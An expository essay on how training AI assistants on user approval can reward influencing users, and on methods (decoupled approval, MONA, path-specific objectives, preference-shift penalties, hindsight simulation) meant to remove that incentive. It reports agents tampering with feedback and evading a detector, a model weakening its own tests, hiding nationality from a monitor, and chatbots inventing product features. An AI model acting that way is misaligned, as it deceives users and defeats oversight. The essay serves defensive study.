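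The claim that optimising an AI assistant for approval flattens its users' ratings is an inference from measurements in online markets, patient surveys and recommender experiments. Ratings of warm and cold assistants converged in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but this is only a partial parallel because users found the two about equally helpful throughout. A developer could test the inference by having independent experts sort a sample of answers from each version of an assistant into beneficial and not beneficial, and checking whether the gap in thumbs-up rates between the two groups narrows from one version to the next.

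## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Experts who sort an assistant's answers into beneficial and not beneficial often judge by what the user wants. If her wants have changed, they must choose between the old ones and the new. Calling a rating corrupted involves the same choice. If a user has learned to recognise weak advice, she will rate it lower than she used to, and her new ratings are better evidence than her old ones, but the reverse is true if she has come to expect flattery.

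*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that two groups of participants followed simpler patterns in their moral judgments in later sessions, taking fewer features of each case into account. They may have stopped thinking about all the information, in which case an AI system should learn from their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide. The paper concludes that developers need to understand why people's preferences changed.

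Carroll and colleagues introduce the problem through the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to disregard this and order fast food. The assistant can refuse, which overrides the person now giving the instructions, or comply, which ignores a request she made for this very situation.

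In another version of the story, the company has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her, and she ends up eating badly without guilt. When she first asked for help, she might have been horrified by this outcome. Her final approval is sincere, but whether it is corrupt depends on whether it is judged by her original preferences or her later ones.

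### Eight rules for choosing the judge

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every state the user could reach. They compared eight objectives, or rules for deciding what a system should maximise, on small examples. In the familiar ones, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, clickbait disillusions a reader, and an AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired. In another, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and in any of the three states would regard staying stuck as the worst outcome.

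| Objective | Rule | A case it handles | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Score each step by the person's preferences at that step | Leaves Derek alone | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Myopic | Choose each step by her present preferences and ignore later steps | Leaves Bob alone | Shows clickbait |
| Initial | Score every step by her preferences at the start | Leaves Bob alone | Pushes Derek into poetry |
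| Final | Score every step by her preferences at the end | Avoids clickbait | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Natural shifts | Score each step by the preferences she would have had by then without the system | Leaves Bob alone | Pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Use real-time scores, but let her preferences develop only as they would have without the system | Leaves Bob and Derek alone | Never helps anyone to want something better |
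| Privileged | Score every step by one chosen user state | Leaves Bob alone, if the chosen state is his natural one | Pushes Derek into poetry, if the chosen state is his ambitious one |
| ParetoUD | Allow only policies that every reachable state rates at least as highly as doing nothing, then pick one that no other allowed policy improves on | Helps Taylor to choose | May frighten a man into drinking more water |

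The real-time and myopic objectives use the preferences a person has at the moment being evaluated. Ignoring later moments protects Bob, because the system never counts the approval he would give after his conversion. But it also leaves out the reader's later disillusionment.

The final objective is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but it rewards a system for whatever it can get someone to think by the end. A system following it would influence Bob even if it had only one step, because the converted Bob approves of that step more strongly than the unconverted Bob approves of being left alone. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to this objective, since annotators judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation has the same weakness.

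The natural-shifts and constrained objectives both refer to how the person would have developed without the system, which may not be a good guide. Without the system, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the natural-shifts objective pushes him into becoming one. The constrained objective rules out this pushing, but it also stops a tutor or therapy chatbot from changing what people value, and that change may be why they use the chatbot or tutor.

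Under the privileged objective, the designer chooses which preferences to judge outcomes by. A well-known candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a state. If they are right, a developer could not collect ratings from anyone in it.

ParetoUD takes its name from Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". It allows encouragement towards either of Taylor's careers, although the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better. It also avoids comparing how strongly a person approves in different states. However, an objection in any one state is enough to rule out an action. Diana doesn't want nudges while she is tired, so the system does nothing for her.

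Unanimous approval is not a complete safeguard either. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original standards, his day improves from −1 to 0. Two units are also better than one by his anxious standards, although he now scores the day at −5. The change is an improvement by both standards because each compares the outcomes at a fixed level of anxiety, which leaves out the increase in anxiety. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

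### Locked in by an earlier self

Carroll and colleagues show that using only a person's initial preferences can harm her in two ways, even though the system gains nothing from her later approval and so might seem to have no incentive to change her.

An AI system may prevent a person's preferences from changing. Suppose a company learns what Charlie, a user of a therapy chatbot, currently approves of, and then trains the chatbot to maximise that approval over long simulated conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because the chatbot's encouragement may have kept his views from changing. The paper calls this reward lock-in.

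The system may also change a person to satisfy preferences they used to have. Derek initially prefers a life of poetry, so an assistant that optimises for his initial preferences motivates him to become a poet. He then finds that he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10. The assistant still uses his initial preferences, so it keeps encouraging him and locks him into a life he no longer wants.

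### Do the examples show that every rule fails?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are so cautious that they often recommend doing nothing. The evidence for this is uneven. Six objectives each produce behaviour that the researchers mark as undesirable in at least one of five worked examples, but the constrained objective and ParetoUD do so in none. The main argument against those two is that a system that does nothing misses the good it could do. This is plausible for a tutor or a therapist, but the researchers themselves mark leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable.

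The examples show that failures can happen, but not how often they would, and they cover only eight of the possible objectives. A more general argument is that Bob's and Diana's cases are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only states, actions and scores must treat the two people alike. If it nudges Diana, it also converts Bob. Someone who thinks that Diana should be nudged and Bob left alone must therefore reject every such rule, including those that nobody has yet proposed. The argument depends on the mathematical description leaving out whatever makes the cases different, such as whether Diana, when tired, wishes she were fitter. Carroll and colleagues reply that in practice developers will struggle to elicit everything that matters.

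Part of the pessimism comes from looking for a single rule that finds the best policy in every case. It is unclear which of Taylor's preferences should count, yet helping with either career is clearly acceptable. Designers could also use different rules for different products. Carroll and colleagues accept that this works in simple cases, but a general assistant or a social-media feed involves too many kinds of choice for anyone to write a rule for each. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Settling for acceptable behaviour makes Taylor's case easy but helps less with Alice's, because her earlier and later selves disagree about whether the assistant should order the food at all.

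### Lost ambitions and adaptive preferences

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead* attributes to Parfit the thesis that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and expresses some doubts about his case for it. If the thesis also applies to those who help us, the assistant should stop encouraging Derek once he has lost his ambition. But by the same reasoning, an assistant that talked Alice out of caring about her health would remove the reason to honour her original request.

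Parfit (1973) argues that past commitments bind a person less as her psychological connections to her earlier self weaken, which is another reason to give early wishes less weight. This might matter if Alice had made her request forty years ago. After a few months she is probably still much the same person, so the request keeps most of its weight.

Neither argument addresses what caused the change, which is central to the debate about adaptive preferences. These are preferences people form in response to the options they have, typically by ceasing to want what they cannot get. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees and traces the problem to covert influence, where a preference has an explanation that the person cannot be aware of. Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*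 (2001), is more concerned with welfare. If someone has learned to want little because of poverty or oppression, giving her what she wants does not make her life go well.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites adaptive preferences as one reason not to align AI with the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. By the same reasoning, high approval from the users in Wei and colleagues' simulation is weak evidence that losing variety did them no harm.

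Adaptation does not make a preference worthless. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey notes that few commentators would dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. The car-crash survivor who came to value friendships more has also adapted to having fewer options, but her friends would be wrong to discount what she now says she wants.

### Preferences about preferences

None of the eight objectives lets a person directly score a change in herself. Diana can rate being nudged, but not becoming someone who likes exercise. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system can't tell welcome influence from manipulation without knowing people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike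 mushrooms and wish she liked them. People also care how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes they bring about themselves by learning, but not changes that somebody else engineers without their permission. Ashton and Franklin object to penalising a recommender for every "unnatural" shift it causes, because some users want the shift. One version of the proposal in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* would impose such a penalty.

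Meta-preferences help with the simpler version of Alice's story. If she wants fast food tonight but wishes she didn't, her original request still reflects what she wants for herself. If she has recovered and no longer needs the diet, the request is out of date. The assistant can ask her which is true, but her answer may not settle the matter. Ashton and Franklin point out that people with a guilty pleasure do not always want to lose it.

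They also propose that a recommender ask for consent before it shows someone material that would change her tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance. To do this, the system would have to predict its own effects on her tastes. A more modest proposal is to show users what the system has inferred about them, so that a person who watched a few 1970s musicals can say whether she really likes them.

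Designers who would rather consult an idealised version of the user still need meta-preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that the usual conditions for idealised preferences, such as full information and freedom from pressure, are themselves meta-preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses meta-preferences as limits on which policies a system may adopt, including how far it may shift a person's beliefs, rather than as a reward to maximise. The system then gains no reward for satisfying a meta-preference, though it could still gain by persuading the user to relax a limit.

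The main objection to relying on meta-preferences is that a recommender could change those first and then change a user's preferences with her approval. Ashton and Franklin concede this, but they do not know how easy it would be. They think meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now but not her wish to be healthy. They accept that a chronic illness can change even this wish, and they do not measure how well it would survive months of conversation with a persuasive chatbot.

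Carroll and colleagues describe another reply, from a 2001 book by George on preferences and welfare. It holds that most changes affect only ordinary preferences, and that even when meta-preferences change too, one can still assess a person's welfare as long as the two do not move together. In the second version of Alice's story they do move together, because the assistant changes both what she eats and how she feels about it, so the reply fails where it is most needed. A designer could instead record Alice's meta-preferences before she first used the assistant, but holding her to that record would be another form of lock-in.

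The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that a nudge is legitimate only if the person approves of it both before and after. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that it was enough for her to judge herself better off afterwards, but Pettigrew objected that manipulation can produce this judgment. Soothing Alice fails his test because she would have refused it at the start. Nudging Diana would also fail, because her refusal while tired is enough to rule it out. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to systems that act over many steps, and is just as cautious.

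*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of any person's preferences. A standard modelled on a good dietitian might require the assistant to remind Alice of her request, let her decide, and never try to talk her out of a justified worry about her health. Changing Alice's preferences would not change this standard, but someone other than Alice would have to decide what good assistance is.

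## Training methods that stop rewarding influence on users

Developers can agree that a system should not score higher for changing a user, even if they disagree about which version of the user should count. Filters and extra safety data fell short in Williams and colleagues' experiments, but other researchers have changed what training rewards. Their methods don't make users harder to influence, but they should reduce or remove the reward for influencing them.

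### Rating one action while taking another

When a user rates an answer she has just read, her rating reflects both her opinion of the answer and the answer's influence on her. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the two in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* by asking for feedback on a different action from the one the system takes.

1. The system observes the current situation.
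2. It draws two actions independently from the same policy: one to carry out, and one to ask about, which they call the query.
3. It carries out the first action, which may distort the feedback that follows.
4. A supervisor scores the query, taking into account the consequences it would have had.
5. Training raises or lowers the probability of the query according to its score.

Suppose a user in her normal mood would rate an assistant's frank answers 7 and its flattering answers 5. Receiving flattery also cheers her up, which adds 4 points to the next rating she gives. If she rates the answer she has just received, flattering answers score 9 and frank ones 7. Under decoupled approval, the answer she rates is chosen independently of the one she receives, so she may receive a flattering answer and rate a frank one. If the assistant flatters her half the time, her improved mood adds an average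 of 2 points to both kinds of answer, so frank answers score 9 and flattering ones 7.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Let δ(*k*) be the undistorted approval of query *k*, *c* the distortion, and π(*k*) the probability that the policy picks *k*. The average update to the policy is proportional to

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*)∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*)∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] E[∇log π(*k*)].

The right-hand side has two separate terms because *c* depends on the action taken, which the system drew independently of *k*. The last term is zero because the action probabilities add up to 1 however the policy changes. On average, the policy therefore changes exactly as it would without the distortion.

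This proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to the score of every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises approval specifically for itself, which they call a self-aggrandizing action.

Flattery may be a self-aggrandizing action. In the earlier formula *s* = *b* + θ*f*, suppose a frank answer has benefit 7 and no flattery, while a flattering answer has benefit 5 and one unit of flattery. Receiving a flattering answer raises θ from 1 to 3 for the next rating. If the assistant flatters with probability *p*, flattering answers score 6 + 2*p* on average and frank ones score 7. Training therefore favours frank answers when *p* is below one half and flattering answers when it is above, so the method would keep a mostly frank assistant frank but make a mostly flattering one flatter more. This is consistent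 with the suspicion of Uesato and colleagues that their guarantee could survive if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

Decoupling is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a robot. A supervisor can judge a description of a robot's action without the robot performing it, but a user has to read a chatbot's answer to rate it, and the answer influences her as she reads. The method works better for actions outside the conversation, such as sending an email, or with raters other than the user. Even then, raters have to imagine the consequences of actions the system never took.

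### Tests with movable feedback

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a platform Kumar and colleagues built to study agents that can interfere with their own feedback. In this simulated 3D world, the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block distorts only the next reading, much as a user's passing mood would, while moving the other distorts every later reading, like a lasting change in the user's preferences.

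In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 points and ended the episode. The supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the value of each action from the true rewards. It did not penalise the agent for moving the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

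| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
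| True rewards, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent that learned from rewards went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions mostly gathered apples, but tampered when their route took them past a block. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as for the agent that received true rewards and so had nothing to gain from the blocks.

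Most of the reduction came from replacing rewards with approval, which training optimised one action at a time. That comparison is confounded, because the simulated supervisor also gave the approval agents much better information about which actions were worth taking. The comparison between 18% and 6% isolates the effect of decoupling more clearly. Each figure averages only two training runs, although for these agents the runs differed by less than 3 percentage points.

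The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector stopped 98% of episodes with an agent that had not trained against it, but one that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The filter in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment had a similar weakness.

REALab is an easier setting than a conversation, because an agent can collect apples without going near the blocks, whereas a chatbot affects its rater with every message. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be harder to avoid when the task requires talking to the person who gives the feedback.

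### Approval of single steps

Some developers already use process supervision, which rewards a system for each step of a task instead of only for the result. Step-by-step scores do not by themselves remove the incentive to influence users, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores up. If a reply makes a user dependent on the system, training credits that reply with the high scores she gives to later replies.

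Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step *i* to maximise

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

whereas MONA maximises only *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ. Here *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward, and *a*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Training has four parts.

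1. The system takes a step, such as writing one reply.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the step will be later, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training adjusts the policy to earn a higher score for this step alone.
4. The system takes its next step, which gets a separate score.

In Carroll and colleagues' examples, purely short-sighted training rewards clickbait. The overseer's estimate guards against this, because an overseer who expects a headline to disappoint readers can rate it lower. The system can still learn long-term strategies, as long as someone can see in advance why each step is worthwhile.

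Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two tasks of two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward if the tests were correct and another if the program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but very simple tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The first step had lowered the standard for the second, much as a chatbot might lower its user's standards. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it had not seen. Both methods used the same step-by-step rewards, and the researchers ran each ten times. They had instructed the model to start as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the problems to improve much, and they believe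 this instruction affected how it learned.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hid the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

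The benefit disappears if the approval depends on what happens afterwards. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval. Although training was still myopic, the model again learned to hide nationality. A company that used next week's return visits as its measure of approval would make the same mistake.

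An accurate forecast can also bring back the incentive to influence users. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who relies on a prediction market, where traders notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. A product team that scored replies by expected engagement would likewise reward those it expected to hook users. The overseer has to judge whether a step is good for the user rather than predict whether she will approve later.

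MONA does not prevent influence that is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues state that it cannot solve sycophancy, because one flattering reply can earn high approval immediately. They also point out that a system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about what a step will lead to. Designers can choose the size of a step, but it has to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

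MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that nobody recognises in advance. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for systems much more capable than those of early 2025. They did not recommend it for the systems of that time, because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

### Leaving changed preferences out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) keep long-term planning but exclude one source of reward from it. They separate the "delicate" part of the world, which is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a goal for, from the rest. For a recommender, the user's preferences might be delicate, but her loyalty to the service might not be.

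In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it affects. The recommender's choice of articles affects the user's preferences and her loyalty. Both affect clicks, which are the reward, and loyalty also affects preferences, because a frequent visitor sees more articles. A path-specific objective removes the arrows to preferences from the choice of articles and from loyalty. It keeps the arrow from preferences to clicks, so the recommender is still rewarded for showing the user what she likes, but no longer for clicks it gained by changing what she likes.

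1. The designer decides which parts of the world are delicate.
2. The designer chooses a default policy and estimates how the delicate parts would develop under it.
3. For each possible action, training calculates the reward from the action's real effects on everything else, with the delicate parts set to their default values.
4. Training favours the actions with the highest calculated reward.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed, an agent could gain by showing a strong-left reader seven right-wing articles before 23 left-wing ones. If training scores every article as if her preferences had stayed the same, the seven right-wing articles are worth 0.7 clicks and the 23 left-wing ones 9.2. The polarising plan then scores 9.9, against 12 for 30 left-wing articles, so the agent does better by leaving her preferences alone.

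To use the method, a designer must know how preferences would have developed by default, and what the user would then have clicked. Experiments generally cannot measure this over more than one step, because nobody can show a user one series of articles while her preferences develop as if she had seen another. The designer therefore needs a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three approximations: simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a rule for how preferences normally change, or holding preferences at their current value. Decoupled approval fits the same framework, with the default drawn separately from the system's own policy.

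They illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but someone is standing on the short route, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if he were still on the path, so pushing him gains nothing and it takes the long route. But if he falls in by accident, it takes the short route. By the same reasoning, an assistant trained this way would have no incentive to make a user dependent, but it could still take advantage of dependence that arose for other reasons.

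The larger test used Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt changed only how its outer loop scored the competing networks, so that the scores ignored gains from shifts in users' interests. Averaged over 100 runs, all three approximations reduced these shifts over 2,000 steps, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The audience still changed as quickly as before, because the researchers had chosen to let the system influence users' loyalty.

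### Charging for shifts in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes lowering a recommender's score when it shifts users' preferences, while still counting the clicks that result from those shifts. A company would need only its logs of what users saw and chose, plus an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

1. Train a model on the logs to infer each user's preferences and predict how they will change.
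2. Use it to simulate users of a new recommender before release.
3. Simulate the same users with a baseline, a recommender that shows items at random.
4. Score the items that users of the new recommender choose by three sets of preferences: the ones they have developed, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed under the baseline.
5. Train the recommender to maximise a weighted sum of the three scores.

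The user model represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers *u* and an item as another list *x*. The item's value to her is *u* · *x*, which is high when the two lists match. The probability that she picks an item is proportional to the product of how common it is on the screen and *e* to the power β*u* · *x*. A larger β makes her choices more predictable.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that the recommender could satisfy easily, and some preferences made them more predictable. The researchers chose this set-up so that reinforcement learning would exploit the incentive to shift preferences. The table gives average total scores over ten steps for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

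| Scored by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Baseline preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-term training without the penalty produced the highest engagement, but its recommendations were ones that the users' original selves would not have valued. Adding the penalty made the recommendations suit the original users much better. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so its increase is not separate evidence of benefit. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but for the long-term recommender it was 30%, which a company might find hard to accept.

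A real company would have to train and test with the learned user model instead of the true one. The researchers tried this with a model trained on 7,500 simulated histories. The penalised recommender again did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate of the unpenalised recommender's sum was 7.17, more than twice the true value. A company that relied on such a model to decide whether a recommender was safe to release could therefore be misled.

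Even with the penalty, training rewards some influence. If a shift in preferences raises the score under current preferences by 3 points and lowers each of the other two scores by 1, the sum still rises by 1. A larger weight on the penalty would prevent this but also discourage more of the shifts that people welcome, such as learning to enjoy a new kind of music.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal because it involves a moral judgment about which changes in users are acceptable. The researchers use random recommendations to approximate how people would change without a recommender, but a random feed also shapes its users. If most of the catalogue is sensational, the "natural" shift may be towards sensational material. The choice is even less obvious for a chatbot, since few people would consider random replies a natural alternative.

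### Learning what users want without steering the answer

A system that learns its goal while pursuing it may steer the learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the correct reward. The system's actions can then affect how much it learns about those facts, but not which reward is correct.

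Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Succeeding as a banker earns 10 points and succeeding as a doctor earns 1. If both parents are certain to agree, the choice of parent makes no difference, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can ask the mother and get the easier goal, which makes the process riggable.

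A riggable process can reward wasteful behaviour. Suppose the child loses 2 points by asking the mother, whatever the goal. If either career were fixed as the goal, the child would score higher by asking the father. But the child who asks the mother becomes a banker and scores 8, while the child who asks the father becomes a doctor and scores 1. Similarly, an assistant might annoy its user with leading questions if her answers gave it an easier job.

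A system that cannot push the learning in one direction on average can still benefit from influencing it. In another of the paper's examples, an agent's goal is to win a chess match, and a coin toss decides which side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal, so that it will try to make the opponent win. Whether or not it does this, the chance that it ends up wanting White to win is one half. But the agent benefits from reversing its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

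To make learning from users uninfluenceable, a designer has to decide in advance which facts determine the reward. One option is to use what each user wanted when she signed up. Her later ratings then serve only as evidence of those original wants, and the system gains nothing by flattering her into giving higher ratings. But if she changes her mind for good reasons, the system has to ignore that change too, which risks the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. If the designer counts her later wants instead, the system can influence them, so the learning is no longer uninfluenceable.

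Armstrong and colleagues also propose a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with simple agents in a grid world. As Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe it, the reward depends on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. A user could then change her mind as she would have without the agent, but the designer would have to estimate those changes, as with the path-specific method.

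An uninfluenceable process also doesn't guarantee that the system learns the right goal. Everitt and colleagues' results on corrupted rewards still apply, so a system that treats ratings as evidence needs information about which ones are unreliable. If the designer wrongly assumes that grateful users have received good advice, the system will learn the wrong goal even though it has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

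### Influence without an incentive

The five methods require different kinds of knowledge, and each leaves some ways for a system to gain by influencing its users or supervisors.

| Method | What the designer needs | What can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Accurate approval of actions not taken, and distortions that affect all queries equally | Actions that raise approval of themselves |
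| MONA | An overseer who can judge a step before its consequences arrive | Flattering or misleading the overseer within a step |
| Path-specific objectives | A list of delicate things and a forecast of how they would develop by default | Influence on anything missing from the list |
| Penalties on preference shifts | A model of users and a baseline | Shifts that gain more than the penalty |
| Uninfluenceable learning | A rule, set in advance, for what determines the reward | Changes in the user that the rule itself rewards |

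None of these methods prevents accidental influence. In the news simulation, even a recommender that chose articles at random shifted users' interests somewhat, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore argue that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its undirected side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition they call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions. But they also describe a case in which the articles a user finds most interesting happen to be those that would radicalise her. A recommender that only tried to interest her would radicalise her without any incentive to do so. Of the five methods, only the penalty on preference shifts directly discourages such side effects, and only when the user model predicts them.

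These methods work best against strategies that give up approval now to gain more later. Flattery can win approval immediately. An assistant that gets no reward for making users more receptive to flattery is still rewarded for flattering them, and it may change them as a side effect. To prevent this, a developer would also have to correct the ratings of individual answers.

The experiments simulated users with programs or language models, so they do not show how much any of the methods would reduce lasting changes in real people. To measure this, a developer could train two copies of a chatbot on the same ratings, rewarding one for a user's later ratings and the other only for the user's rating of each reply. The developer would then randomly assign users to one copy or the other and have them rate the same prewritten answers before and after several weeks of use, as in the test proposed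 earlier. The results would show whether the copy rewarded for later ratings had shifted its users' standards more.

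## Ways to measure benefit apart from approval

A company that adopted any of these training methods would still need to check whether its users were better off, and it could not do so with the ratings used in training. It can get better evidence by asking users at a different time, asking other people, or examining records. These measures cost more to collect than thumbs-up ratings, and a system trained on them could learn to corrupt them too.

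### Asking after the consequences are known

Users usually rate an answer before they know how things turned out. A company can wait a week and ask again, but many users won't reply. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to avoid the wait by simulating the outcome.

In their main task, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of three products' features, but the shopper can't.

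1. The shopper asks about the products, and the chatbot answers.
2. She buys one of them or leaves without buying.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, so a buyer learns whether her television has 8K resolution.
4. She says which of two such conversations served her better, and the chatbot trains on these preferences.

Training on immediate feedback skips step 3. In both cases, Llama-3.1-70B played the shoppers, and the chatbots were smaller Llama models. The researchers scored each shopper's true utility as −1 if she bought something that failed her requirement and 0 if she bought nothing. If the product met her requirement, her utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable set cost $800 scored 0.8.

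Training the chatbot on immediate feedback raised shoppers' satisfaction but pushed their true utility below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training it on simulated hindsight raised both satisfaction and utility. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
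|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used only the immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots, although one left the average shopper worse off than if she had bought nothing.

The method works because a false claim can raise a shopper's expectations but not the simulated outcome, which comes from a model that doesn't take the chatbot's claims into account. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, since its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. A chatbot might still learn to steer shoppers towards products that the simulation overrates.

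Hindsight is easy to simulate when a table contains the facts. If a user had quarrelled with his brother, the simulation would have to guess how the brother reacts. People in the study who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second ratings, so those ratings could not show whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, as Williams and colleagues' booking model learned to do.

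Judging a response after its outcome is known corrects false beliefs about that outcome, but not a change in the user's standards. A user who has come to expect flattery will probably still expect it next week. If a company trained an assistant on real delayed ratings, the assistant could also earn higher ratings by explaining away a bad result before the user rated it.

### Comparison groups that last for months

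A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom a company keeps on an older or neutral system while everyone else gets the new one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook holdout whose feeds gave less weight to post quality, for example by no longer penalising clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A typical launch experiment lasts one or two weeks, so its results would have favoured removing the penalties.

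A holdout measures the total effect of a new system. Having both groups rate the same fixed answers, as in the test proposed earlier for experiments, can show how much of that effect comes from better answers and how much from changed users. Suppose that after six months, users of the new assistant rate the answers they receive 4.4 on average, while the holdout group rates the answers it receives 3.9. The company then shows both groups the same sample of answers from each assistant, without saying which assistant wrote them.

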